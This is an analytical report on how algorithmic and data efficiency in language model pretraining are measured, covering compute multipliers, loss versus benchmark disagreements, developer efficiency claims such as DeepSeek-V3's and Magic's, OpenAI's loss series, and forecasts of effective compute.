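The grid probably also understates the importance of recipes, because it measures them only by compute saved. Patel and Han think that architecture research mattered mainly because it made large runs possible. Large models can become unstable or run out of memory, and much of the work on architecture since GPT-2 has gone into preventing this. Normalising the attention scores, for example, may save little compute in a small model that would have trained anyway. Every model in the grid also had a context of only 2,048 tokens, so cheaper attention could show little benefit. Patel and Han add that they tuned mainly the learning rate, which makes the recipe multipliers less certain than their error bars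 suggest.

### The case that most progress is data progress

Before this experiment, AI researcher Beren Millidge had argued that most of what forecasters call algorithmic progress comes from data. He points out that Alibaba's Qwen3 has almost the same architecture and training method as Meta's much older Llama 2, but performs far better. Qwen3's developers had more text, and that text was much closer to the skills that benchmarks test. He also cites Microsoft's Phi models, which improved substantially at a fixed size and compute budget, and the roughly $1 billion a year that Scale AI and Surge AI each earn, mostly by labelling data for large AI companies.

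Millidge thinks progress in data is also easy to overlook because nobody releases the models needed to measure it. A model of GPT-4's size trained on GPT-3's dataset would show how much the newer data contributed, but developers have no reason to publish one. He proposed training models with old and new recipes on both old and new data at fixed compute, and expected the data to account for most of the gain. Patel and Han's result supports this, at least for small models. The comparison of Qwen3 with Llama 2 is weaker evidence, because a larger dataset also means more training compute under the 6ND rule.

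In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho calls this the best argument for the importance of data but doubts that the numbers add up. Some studies try to exclude models trained on synthetic data or on the outputs of stronger models and still find very fast progress. But he thinks data explains the most recent gains better than scale-dependent architectures do, because capabilities kept improving in a year when training compute grew little.

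One objection to Millidge comes from attempts to break the historical gain into its parts. Ho and colleagues estimate a total gain of 22,000x from 2012 to 2023, and Gundlach and colleagues attribute 3,360x of it to changes in architecture, optimisers and the split of compute. That leaves a factor of 6.5 for everything else, including data, and the first version of the Gundlach paper left only 3.2. But one of its co-authors has said that they don't claim data fills the gap, or that their accounting explains capabilities more broadly. Both totals are extrapolations, so the ratio between them is unreliable. They also measure progress by loss on fixed text, which can miss most of the benefit of better data.

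### Why loss and benchmark scores disagree

Loss on a fixed text averages over all its tokens, and most of them have little to do with the skills a benchmark tests. Suppose a test text consists of 99% general prose and 1% worked mathematics. A developer adds mathematics to the training data and removes some prose, with these invented results:

| | Loss on prose | Loss on mathematics | Average loss |
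|---|---|---|---|
| Old data | 2.00 | 1.50 | 1.995 |
| New data | 2.01 | 1.00 | 2.000 |

If new training data makes a model's average loss slightly worse, the data has a compute multiplier below 1 when measured by loss. On a mathematics benchmark, the same change could be worth far more than 10x. Measuring loss on different text could reverse the result, because models tend to do better on text that resembles their training data. Patel and Han used benchmarks for this reason.

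Loss is a fairer measure when both models train on the same data. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) found that changing the pretraining data had the largest effect on the relation between a model's loss and its performance on other tasks, while changing the tokenizer, model size, optimiser settings or even architecture had little or no effect. Two recipes that reach equal loss on the same data should therefore produce models with similar abilities, but models trained on different datasets may differ greatly at equal loss.

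Benchmark scores can also mislead. In Patel and Han's tests, training on the Pile, which includes research papers, computer code and patents, gave worse results than training on OpenWebText, probably because little of that material helps with multiple-choice questions in everyday English. A programming benchmark might have reversed the ranking. The GPT-NeoX recipe scored below GPT-2's at 10^19 FLOP despite a lower loss on a separate text collection, and Patel and Han suspect noise in the benchmark.

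At the frontier, the two measures have diverged for years at a time. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4 on the company's internal code. According to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a commentary on these figures, the loss was hardly lower for GPT-5.2, almost three years after GPT-4. It concludes that OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning.

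That is probably right about capability, but pretraining may still have become more efficient. If a later base model reached GPT-4's loss with a fifth of the compute, its multiplier would be 5x, but a chart of loss alone would show no change. Pachocki does not give the training compute. According to the commentary, OpenAI also changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the chart may not correct for this.

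### Byrnes's decomposition

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, Steven Byrnes tried to divide up the whole gain. Byrnes is a researcher who says he has never trained a language model.

| Category | Examples | Byrnes's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Core learning method | Mixtures of experts, optimisers | Up to 10x since 2018, beyond the transformer and the better split of compute |
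| Longer context | Smaller key-value caches | Important, but no figure |
| Engineering for particular hardware | FlashAttention, low precision | Perhaps 20x over a crude first version, with a ceiling |
| Data | Expert demonstrations, synthetic text, filtering | Large for benchmarks, but no general figure |
| New kinds of training and use | Learning from human preferences, reasoning, images, tools | Not expressible as efficiency |

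The 10x is roughly the product of 3x for mixtures of experts, under 1.5x for five smaller changes, and 2x for changes that Gundlach and colleagues did not test. Over eight years, that is about 1.3x a year.

Byrnes therefore doubts Dario Amodei's remark that progress had probably reached about 4x a year by 2025, and suspects double counting. Suppose a company buys more chips, its utilisation falls from 60% to 40%, and its engineers bring it back to 60%. This is a real 1.5x improvement, but a forecaster who calculates compute growth at a constant 60% utilisation has already included it, and would count it twice by adding a 1.5x efficiency gain. One commenter replied that Amodei was describing the current rate, which may be higher than the average since 2018.

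Byrnes accepts a gain of about 3x a year for running models and attributes most of it to distillation. A commenter objected that distillation should help only once, when developers first adopt it. Byrnes answered that the stronger models available each year make better teachers. If a 40-billion-parameter model trained by a new teacher matches a 100-billion-parameter model trained by an old one, computation per token falls by a factor of 2.5, even if the distillation method hasn't changed.

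As a check, Byrnes looked at nanochat, Andrej Karpathy's small open-source language model. It matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks but costs about $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. Byrnes suggests that the 600x saving might combine 6x from cheaper hardware, 5x from better learning methods, 2.5x from engineering and 8x from data. He chose these factors to fit the total, so they don't confirm his account. Still, the 5x and 8x are fairly close to the 3.7x and 12.0x that Patel and Han measured seven months later, also with small models.

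The most detailed criticism of the first version, a comment titled *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, lists more than a dozen techniques from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI that Gundlach and colleagues left out, including Muon and finer-grained experts. A co-author of the Gundlach study explained that it covered only the years up to 2023. Byrnes accepted part of the criticism and raised his estimate for the core learning method from 3–5x to 10x.

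The commenter also cites Gopher, which matched the HellaSwag scores of two 2023 model families, Pythia and Cerebras-GPT, with roughly a tenth of the compute. Gopher's developers used no distillation or benchmark-like data, so the commenter treats the gap as evidence of large gains from methods. But Byrnes replied that Gopher's dataset contained about 20 times as much text from books. Because the methods and the data both differ, the comparison can't show how much each contributed.

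Another commenter questioned the categories themselves, because better algorithms produce better synthetic data, and a collection of mathematics problems for reinforcement learning is of little use until someone invents a training method that can exploit it. Patel's *The sample efficiency black hole* similarly describes reinforcement learning as a kind of synthetic data generation, in which the model produces many answers, a checker picks out the correct ones, and training makes those more likely. A grid can't show how much of such a gain comes from the data and how much from the method, because the gain requires both.

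### What reasoning training was worth

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates the value of reasoning training, which uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to work through a problem before answering. It applies the measure used by Davidson and colleagues, compute-equivalent gain, to pairs of models, such as the reasoning model o1 and GPT-4o, the ordinary model o1 is probably based on. To estimate how much pretraining compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, it fits an S-shaped curve of benchmark score against pretraining compute for OpenAI's GPT series.

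Suppose the ordinary model scores 50% and the reasoning model 75%. On the usual logistic (S-shaped) curve, this is a rise in log-odds of ln(0.75/0.25) − ln(0.5/0.5) = 1.1. If ten times more compute also raises the log-odds by 1.1, reasoning training was equivalent to 10x more compute. If it raises them by only 0.8, the multiplier is 10^(1.1/0.8), or about 24x. The estimate depends as much on this slope as on the scores, and Epoch AI had few models with which to fit the slope. The newer models' better recipes probably also make the fitted slope too steep, as in the Rosetta Stone fit to models of all ages, and so make the gain from reasoning look too small.

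For o1, the result was about 9x on GPQA Diamond. Across several pairs of OpenAI and Anthropic models and three science and mathematics benchmarks, the estimates lay between 1x and 100x, with a central value of about 10x. Epoch AI thinks the reasoning models took less than 20% more training compute than the ordinary ones. The pairings are partly guesswork, because OpenAI may have built the reasoning model o3 on GPT-4.1 rather than GPT-4o.

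A single multiplier describes this gain poorly because the gain depends on how long the model thinks. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without extended thinking, so Epoch AI could separate the effect of the training from that of the extra thinking. The two contributed about equally, so a total of 10x would be roughly 3x from each. But with extended thinking, the model generated 10 to 20 times as many tokens. A developer that instead spent ten times as much on pretraining would not pay for those extra tokens with every answer, although a larger model would cost more per token.

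The gain also varies by task. With the longest thinking time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's multiplier was four times as high on competition mathematics as on GPQA Diamond. Reasoning models showed essentially no improvement on about a tenth of the benchmarks examined, and little on creative writing or on guessing where a photograph was taken. Reinforcement learning is easier on tasks with checkable answers, and these tasks are more common in benchmarks than in ordinary work, so an average over benchmarks probably overstates the general gain.

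The gain from reinforcement learning also depends on the base model, which must produce some correct answers to reward. In 1,000 attempts, a model that solves a problem once in 100 tries will produce about ten correct answers, while one that solves it once in a million will usually produce none and learn almost nothing from the same training. Reasoning training would probably have been useless for GPT-2, so the 10x figure can't be applied to smaller models or assumed for larger ones. At the upper end, the comparison is hypothetical, because there may not be enough text for a pretraining run 100 times larger.

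A more useful record gives the score on each benchmark, the training compute before and after, and the average number of tokens per answer. Readers can then decide whether they care about the compute used to build the model or the compute used to run it.

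## Checking the efficiency figures developers publish

Developers usually measure their own compute multipliers, on tests and against baselines they chose themselves, and few outsiders can afford to repeat the training. Readers can still check a good deal from the published figures by asking six questions:

1. Which recipe is the baseline, and did anyone tune it as carefully as the new one?
2. Which test decides that two models are equal?
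3. Did both models train on the same data?
4. Which costs does the figure count: the final run or also the research behind it, and in operations, chip-hours or money?
5. At which compute budget does the multiplier hold, and how far is that from the largest run?
6. Who outside the company has checked the result, and which part of it?

When a company compares its model with a rival's, it is easy to overlook that the two models were also trained on different data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) found that better data saved more compute than better recipes did in their small models.

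The choice of test matters even when everyone uses loss, because the model with the lower loss can get fewer answers right. Suppose every question on a test has two possible answers. One model always gives the right answer a probability of 0.45, so it gets every question wrong, with a loss of 0.80 nats. Another gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 on half of the questions and 0.2 on the rest, so it gets half of them right, but its loss is higher, at 0.86 nats. In *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) argue mathematically that perplexity, the exponential of the loss, can be unsuitable for choosing between models.

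The compute budget at which a gain is measured matters because some gains depend on scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives the made-up example of a mixture of experts that is worth 1.1x at 10^20 FLOP and 4x at 10^25 FLOP. One company could publish 1.1x and another 4x for the same invention. Davidson guesses that companies measure their progress every few months. If so, he expects scale dependence to distort their figures only slightly, and he asks them to publish the data that would settle the question.

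### DeepSeek-V3's 5.6 million dollars

DeepSeek-V3's 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens put its pretraining at 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek's technical report gives the time on its H800 chips and prices it at an assumed rent of $2 an hour:

| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extending the context length | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
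| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| **Total** | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The hours are plausible for a model of this size because they don't require an implausibly efficient cluster. Dividing the operations by the pretraining time gives 3.4 × 10^14 FLOP per second for each chip. That is about 35% of the chip's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, and half that share of its peak in 8-bit arithmetic, which DeepSeek used for most of the multiplications.

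The total covers only the official training run. DeepSeek states that it excludes earlier research and the experiments on architecture, algorithms and data. It also excludes staff, chip purchases and the cost of training the DeepSeek reasoning model whose outputs were used in post-training. If the final run took a fifth of the project's compute, a share invented for illustration, the project's compute bill would be about $28 million. Denain and Wu found that final runs account for a minority of research compute, so a correction of this kind is likely, but their finding doesn't establish its size.

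Converting a training cost into a compute multiplier also requires a baseline. The usual one is Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens using 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, 11.5 times as many as DeepSeek-V3. Llama also took 11 times as many chip-hours, on chips with the same peak speed. DeepSeek's savings therefore came almost entirely from doing fewer operations, mainly because its model uses few of its parameters for each token, rather than from performing more operations per chip-hour. But a large dense model was an inefficient way to reach that level of performance even in 2024, so the 11x partly reflects the choice of baseline.

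### Kimi K3 and Muse Spark

Moonshot AI's claim for Kimi K3 is more modest and has a clearer baseline, the company's previous model, K2. The gain of about 2.5x includes the effect of better training data, so it can't be credited to the new attention design alone. K2 came out in July 2025 and K3 by September 2026, so the rate is at least 2.2x a year, close to the 3x a year that Ho and colleagues found for pretraining.

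For Meta's Muse Spark, Magic cites a gain of 3.3x, also over Kimi K2. Because the baseline is another company's model, the figure doesn't show how much Meta improved on Llama 4, the line that Muse Spark replaced. Dividing 3.3 by K3's 2.5 gives a valid comparison of the two recipes only if both figures came from the same test at a similar budget. The result, a 1.3x advantage for Muse Spark, is small compared with the variation between tests.

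### Magic's 50x

Magic's own results show how large that variation can be. In September 2026 the company reported that it had matched the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about 50 times fewer FLOP, for about $0.5 million. It had trained a series of models with roughly 10^21 to 10^24 FLOP and measured their losses in bits per byte. It fitted a curve to these losses, used the curve to estimate the compute its recipe would need to match each rival, and divided the rival's compute by that estimate.

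On private code, the model trained with 1.58 × 10^23 FLOP and DeepSeek V4 Pro, trained with 9.67 × 10^24 FLOP, both had a loss of 0.202 bits per byte. Dividing the two compute figures gives a ratio of 61x, while the fitted curve gives 48x. Rounding can explain much of the difference. Between the 1.58 × 10^23 FLOP run and the next larger one, the loss fell by only 0.008 while compute rose tenfold, so an error of 0.001 in the loss corresponds to a factor of about 1.3 in compute.

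| Test | Over DeepSeek V4 Pro | Over Kimi K2 | Over Nemotron 3 Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private code | 48x | 31x | 47x |
| Research papers, all subjects | 45x | 41x | 35x |
| Computer science papers | 120x | 108x | 69x |
| Engineering papers | 48x | 49x | 38x |
| Physics papers | 29x | 29x | 24x |
| Mathematics papers | 21x | 16x | 22x |
| Worked solutions to mathematics problems | 127x | 58x | 15x |

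Against DeepSeek V4 Pro, the multiplier ranges from 21x on mathematics papers to 127x on worked solutions. On worked solutions, the multiplier against NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra is 15x, which suggests that Nemotron was 8.5 times as efficient as DeepSeek (127 ÷ 15). On private code, the same calculation gives 1.0, which suggests that the two were equally efficient. A difference in architecture or optimiser is unlikely to make a model 8.5 times as efficient on one kind of text and no more efficient on another, so most of this gap probably comes from the training data.

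Magic chose the tests. The code came from its own repositories and from private ones it had acquired from other start-ups. The worked solutions came from Kimi K3 and were filtered for correct answers, so they favour any model whose training data contains similar text. Magic chose its data mix to build a model for programming and AI research, which is consistent with its large lead on computer science papers. It also tested subjects it had given less weight, such as local news and facts about notable people. For someone who wants a general assistant, those results matter as much as the headline result.

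The company took sensible precautions. It removed test documents that shared a stretch of 96 characters with its training data. It couldn't do this for its rivals' training data, so any test text in that data would make the rivals' models look better. Models can also learn the quirks of the software that extracts text from documents, so the company used different software to prepare its tests than to prepare its training data.

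The multiplier covers the whole recipe, which Magic says includes tens of changes to architecture, optimiser, training objective and data. Thirty changes worth 14% each would multiply to about 50x. Magic kept a change if a curve through three models, spanning a factor of 100 in compute, suggested that it would help at larger scale. Three models give less evidence per change than five budgets would, but the large runs then tested the changes together. Unless someone trains DeepSeek's recipe on Magic's data, or Magic's recipe on DeepSeek's data, nobody can tell how much of the 50x another developer would gain by copying only the architecture and optimiser.

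Part of the gap could come from how the rivals divided their compute between parameters and training tokens. DeepSeek trained V4 Pro on about 675 tokens per active parameter, far more than the 20 that minimise training compute, because a smaller model is cheaper to use. By Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, this choice raised V4 Pro's training compute by a factor of about 1.3 and the smaller V4 Flash's by about 2.1. These figures are rough because the formula comes from dense models, but they explain little of a 48x or 29x gain. Magic gives only the total FLOP for its own models, not their parameter or token counts, so readers can't tell whether those models would cost more to run than DeepSeek's.

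The FLOP count also leaves out the compute used to develop the training recipe. Magic lists three earlier large models, which together took 6.5 × 10^24 FLOP, 41 times as much as the run that matched DeepSeek. DeepSeek's count leaves out its experiments too, so comparing the final runs is fair. But the $0.5 million is only the cost of repeating the final run, as $5.6 million was for DeepSeek-V3. At the price per operation of DeepSeek-V3's pretraining, V4 Pro would have cost about $16 million, so Magic's final run would represent a saving of about 31x in money, well below the direct 61x in operations.

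Magic also checked whether the lower loss led to better answers. After a short period of reinforcement learning, the model that had matched DeepSeek V4 Pro's loss solved 31% of 400 private competition problems, while the finished DeepSeek model solved 65%. DeepSeek's model had presumably received far more reinforcement learning, so its higher score doesn't refute the match in loss. Magic's largest model, pretrained with a sixth of DeepSeek V4 Pro's compute, solved 72%. That is good evidence of an advantage of at least 6x on this kind of problem, but 6x is far from 50x.

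The cloud company Fireworks used its own software to confirm the losses Magic reported for rival models. This rules out the common error of a baseline that looks bad because it was set up incorrectly. Magic had not released its own model when it published the claim, so it is the only source for that model's losses and compute. It reports a 24x improvement between its July and September models alone. Amodei says even 10x multipliers are rare, so a 24x jump would need unusually good evidence.

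Magic also did not include Kimi K3's base model among its baselines. If K3's 2.5x gain over K2 held on all these tests, Magic's advantage over K3 would be about 12x on private code, 43x on computer science papers and 6x on mathematics papers. The headline claim of more than 10x would then hold for code and computer science papers but not for mathematics papers.

### OpenAI's loss series

In November 2026, OpenAI published the losses of its base models since GPT-3.5, measured on a held-out part of its internal code, but gave no compute multiplier. GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and recent models are below 0.8. A model at about 0.76 was the first to produce what Jakub Pachocki calls groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics. Its perplexity is 2.1, compared with 2.7 for GPT-3.5.

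In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) of METR fitted two straight lines to the 13-model series. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. The fit leaves out an unreleased internal model shown on the chart. The researchers call the acceleration very striking and ask for more data to help interpret it.

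Loss fell unevenly over the earlier period, which the average doesn't show. GPT-4's loss was 0.08 below GPT-3.5's, but the blogger thezvi points out that little changed from then until after GPT-5.2. At the new rate, loss falls by 0.08 in about six months. Two straight lines are therefore only a rough summary of the series.

The recent fall has several possible causes. OpenAI attributes it mostly to long-term investment in research and compute and less to automation, although AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models. By the company's own account, then, the curve reflects both efficiency gains and greater scale.

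In *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) offers a more specific version and criticises METR for leaving it out. On this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. When it solved the problem around March 2026, two years of ordinary research took effect at once, and the company could use the chips it had accumulated. The next big improvement came five to six months later, which was enough time for a large training run, since outsiders usually estimate that one takes three to four months. gw thinks other explanations should have to beat this one, but doesn't claim that it is certainly true. It fits the flat stretch well. If it is right, the slope since February is a poor guide to the future, because OpenAI can't clear the same backlog again.

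### Doubts about the measurement

The shape of the curve may also partly reflect OpenAI's change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which, as thezvi notes, the chart may not correct for. If the new tokens are longer, the chart understates progress. Suppose they are 5% longer on this code, an invented figure. GPT-4's loss of 0.91 per old token would then equal 0.956 per new token. The difference of 0.046 is as large as two years of the earlier trend, so correcting for it would make the earlier decline steeper and the acceleration smaller. Measuring loss in bits per byte would avoid the problem.

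According to thezvi, OpenAI also admits that the test set is small. Random errors affect the differences between models less than they affect each model's loss, because all the models predict the same text and a few unusually hard files raise the loss of every model. A small set of code from one company is a bigger problem if it represents other text badly. A developer that puts more code into its training data can lower its model's loss on this test set without improving the model at anything else.

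OpenAI left its oldest models, GPT-2 and GPT-3, out of the chart because, given what they trained on, how well they predict code is a poor guide to their general abilities. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) mentions the share of code in the training data as a place where developers can still find gains. If OpenAI raised that share in early 2026, the chart would show a sudden improvement even if the architecture and budget stayed the same.

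Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI and compute, suspects that the curve's shape is a measurement artefact. thezvi, who relays the objection, doubts this but thinks it possible. A second test set, such as general prose or code from other companies, would be a good check. If the loss curves for both test sets bent at the same time, a change in the share of code would be unlikely to explain the bend.

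In one outside comparison, Microsoft ran its MAI-2 Base model on the same test set, with OpenAI's permission, and reported a loss of 0.819, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. The numbers are directly comparable because both companies use the same tokenizer. Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman notes, in a statement quoted by thezvi, that access to another company's test set is a special case and that other developers may need to measure bits per byte and use new test sets. The two models reached a similar loss, but the comparison doesn't show which company used less compute.

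### What a loss series can't show without compute

A fall in loss gives a rise in effective compute only if one knows the scaling law, including its irreducible loss E. From the short formula L = E + k × C^(−c), the rise between two models is

((L_old − E) / (L_new − E))^(1/c)

The table shows this calculation for the fall from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76, using c = 0.15 as in Hoffmann and colleagues' fit. The last two columns each divide the result by a different hypothetical growth factor for training compute to get the newer recipe's compute multiplier.

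| Assumed E | Rise in effective compute | Multiplier if training compute rose 5x | Multiplier if training compute rose 50x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.3x | 0.7x | 0.07x |
| 0.3 | 6.6x | 1.3x | 0.13x |
| 0.5 | 21x | 4.2x | 0.4x |
| 0.6 | 82x | 16x | 1.6x |
| 0.7 | 4,200x | 850x | 85x |

The same two losses could come from a recipe that got worse or from one that got hundreds of times better. Even with the irreducible loss, E, fixed at 0.6, the multiplier would be 16x or 1.6x depending on how much larger the newer run was. OpenAI states that it doesn't know the irreducible loss of its test set. Code contains many predictable tokens, and the measured losses are already far below the 1.69 that Hoffmann and colleagues give for general text, so that value can't apply here.

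The result also depends on the exponent, which in turn depends on E. A fit that assumes no irreducible loss usually gives a smaller exponent, such as Kaplan and colleagues' 0.05. Using that value instead of 0.15 in the first row raises the growth in effective compute from 3.3x to 37x. Changing E therefore requires refitting the exponent, which can't be done without the compute figures that OpenAI left out.

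The acceleration depends less on these assumptions. The example starts from a loss of 0.88 (again invented), with c = 0.15. If E = 0, a fall of 0.022 a year means effective compute grows 1.2x a year, and a fall of 0.156 means it grows 3.7x. If E = 0.5, the two rates are 1.5x and 34x. If the measurements are sound, effective compute began to grow much faster in either case, but the new rate could be close to the usual one or far above it.

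Outsiders would need each model's training compute, parameter count, number of training tokens, tokenizer and share of code in its data to separate efficiency from scale. Raschka asks for the simplest part of this, the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. It would be more informative to add several models of different sizes, all trained with one old recipe and measured on the same test. Their losses would form a curve showing how quickly loss falls with compute under a fixed recipe, and readers could get a multiplier directly from any newer model that fell below it. Developers may already have such results, because they train small models to plan large ones.

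Anthropic published its own curve later, in December 2026. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by the company's chief science officer, shows that the pretraining losses of its models also fall over time. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees three drawbacks to basing development limits on it. The chart plots loss against time, as OpenAI's does, so a reader who wants a compute multiplier from it faces the same problem.

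## Forecasting capability from compute and efficiency

If the compute used in the largest training runs grows 5x a year and efficiency improves 3x a year, effective compute grows 15x a year. On a logarithmic scale, efficiency accounts for ln 3/ln 15 = 41% of that growth and compute for the other 59%.

If efficiency improves by 1.8x to 6.3x a year, the interval Ho and colleagues give, effective compute grows by 9x to 32x a year. After three years, the high estimate of effective compute is 43 times the low one.

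### If compute grows more slowly

The rate of 5x a year describes the largest training runs, which don't always produce the best models. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) points out that most leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute. That is growth of at most 1.6x a year, so forecasters should also consider a slower rate, such as 2x.

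If efficiency still improves 3x a year, effective compute then grows 6x. But the 3x estimate comes from a period when compute was growing fast, and some efficiency gains increase with scale. In the earlier example with exponents of 0.08 and 0.10, the new recipe's multiplier grows as C^0.25, where C is the compute used to train with that recipe. When C grows 5x a year, the multiplier therefore rises by a factor of 5^0.25, or about 1.5, even if nobody invents anything. If the total efficiency gain is 3x, new inventions contribute only the remaining factor of 2.

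When compute grows 2x a year, the gain from scale shrinks to 2^0.25 ≈ 1.19x, so efficiency improves 2 × 1.19 ≈ 2.4x a year.

| Scenario | Compute, per year | Efficiency, per year | Effective compute, per year | Efficiency's share | Effective compute after three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast compute growth | 5x | 3x | 15x | 41% | 3,375x |
| Slower compute, efficiency unchanged | 2x | 3x | 6x | 61% | 216x |
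| Slower compute, efficiency partly scale-dependent | 2x | 2.4x | 4.8x | 56% | About 110x |
| Fixed compute, efficiency partly scale-dependent | 1x | 2x | 2x | 100% | 8x |

A forecaster using the same numbers can count the gain from scale twice. On the new recipe's own scaling curve, 5 times more compute is worth 5 × 1.5 = 7.5 times more on the reference recipe's curve. This 7.5x already includes the gain from scale. Multiplying it by the full 3x, which also includes that gain, gives 22.5x a year instead of 15x, and after three years the forecast is 3.4 times too high. Multiplying 7.5x by the 2x from new inventions, or 5x by the full 3x, gives the correct 15x.

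### Why scaling depends on efficiency

Compute can't grow 5x a year for long through higher spending alone. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, cites a rise of about 1.3x a year in computing speed per dollar, so spending on the largest run must grow 5/1.3 = 3.8x a year. At that rate, the cost of the largest run would rise from $200 million to about $170 billion in five years. If a developer instead aimed for 5x annual growth in effective compute, and its training recipe became 3x more efficient each year, its spending would need to grow only 1.3x a year, reaching about $700 million per run after five years.

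Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, turns this into a general argument. Suppose a developer uses the same physical resources every year, while the computation it gets out of them doubles β times a year. The compute accumulated by year t is then

C(t) = C₀ × (1 + (2^(β × t) − 1)/(β × ln 2))

and reducible loss falls to (C(t)/C₀)^(−κ) of its starting value, where κ is the exponent of the scaling law. Lu uses κ = 0.063 for illustration. One of the values Lu considers for β is 0.75, which corresponds to the 16-month halving time that Hernandez and Brown found for image recognition.

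| | Fall in reducible loss, years 1 to 5 | Fall in reducible loss, years 6 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency doubles every 16 months | 18% | 15% |
| Efficiency stays the same | 11% | 4% |

If efficiency keeps doubling, loss keeps falling at nearly the same pace, but without those doublings progress soon fades. The formula overstates progress in the second case because it adds up compute over all the years as if one model kept training. Developers usually start new runs, and with a constant budget and constant efficiency, each new run would be no better than the last.

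Lu concludes that efficiency doublings are "required", which is too strong for the short run because a growing budget can replace them for some years. Lu also counts better chips, lower-precision arithmetic and better use of the hardware as efficiency, so multiplying Lu's efficiency gains by a 5x growth in training compute counts the better chips twice.

### From effective compute to a capability score

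Forecasting capability requires a formula that links it to effective compute. Ho and colleagues fitted one using their scale for benchmarks, and Epoch AI bases its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) on the same scale. In their fit, capability rises with effective compute, C, as 0.168 × ln(C), so multiplying C by 15 adds 0.168 × ln 15 = 0.45 points.

For the 29 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5, this forecasts a rise of 1.10, close to the actual rise of 1.05, but an overestimate of compute growth may have offset an underestimate of efficiency gains. The forecast assumed 49x from compute and 14x from efficiency. The actual rise corresponds to about 520 times more effective compute. If GPT-5 used less than three times GPT-4's training compute, as most leading models of the period did, efficiency must have supplied at least 170x, or more than 8x a year.

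The 520x is itself uncertain, because the slopes for LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1 alone would give 190x and 6,300x.

GPT-5 is also the clearest case of capability rising while training compute fell. Each earlier full generation of GPT used about 100 times more training compute than the one before, but Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 very likely used less than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. GPT-5 was still better than GPT-4.5 at many useful tasks, including coding and search.

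The likely reason is post-training. Until 2024, developers typically spent about 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training. Reasoning techniques then made extra post-training much more productive, allowing roughly a tenfold cut in pretraining. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model like GPT-4.5 needs $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training. With the new techniques, $20 million and $2 million are enough, which makes training about 9 times cheaper. A forecast from training compute alone would have put the cheaper model 0.37 points lower.

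OpenAI could in principle have applied the same techniques to GPT-4.5, but post-training a larger model takes more high-quality data and more time and compute for experiments, and OpenAI was under pressure from competitors. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's total spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. The final training run probably shrank while the compute used to develop the model grew.

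This saving is hard to repeat. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. If it started at 1% of pretraining compute, it would equal pretraining after eight months, and further increases would then noticeably enlarge the total training budget. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5. An efficiency rate measured during this shift to post-training is a poor basis for forecasting later years.

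### Experiments as a limit

Finding better architectures and training methods also takes compute. Barnett catalogued 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and added up the operations in the experiments that introduced each one. The original transformer experiments took 4 × 10^19 FLOP, about 1/80,000 of DeepSeek-V3's pretraining. Nine of the innovations took almost no operations, because they calculate the same result in a better way and need only short tests. Some of these tests still need many chips. Testing ZeRO, which divides the data structures used to train a model among chips, took hardware about as fast as 50 H100s.

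For the other innovations, compute per innovation grew 2.5x a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.9x to 3.4x. If this continued, the median innovation in 2028 would take 10^24 FLOP, almost a third of DeepSeek-V3's pretraining compute. Slower growth in computing power could therefore also slow the search for more efficient methods. If experiments need 2.5x as much compute each year and researchers get only 2x as much, researchers who start with enough will have about a third of what they need after five years.

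But researchers may have run larger experiments because they had the compute, not because they needed it, and Barnett expects them to economise if compute becomes scarce. He calculates that a limit equal to GPT-2's training compute, or to the speed of eight H100s, would have ruled out only about half of the innovations. This count gives the transformer the same weight as a slightly simpler normalisation step, so it doesn't show how much of the total efficiency gain researchers would still have achieved. The catalogue also leaves out failed experiments, later tests at large scale and everything that companies kept secret.

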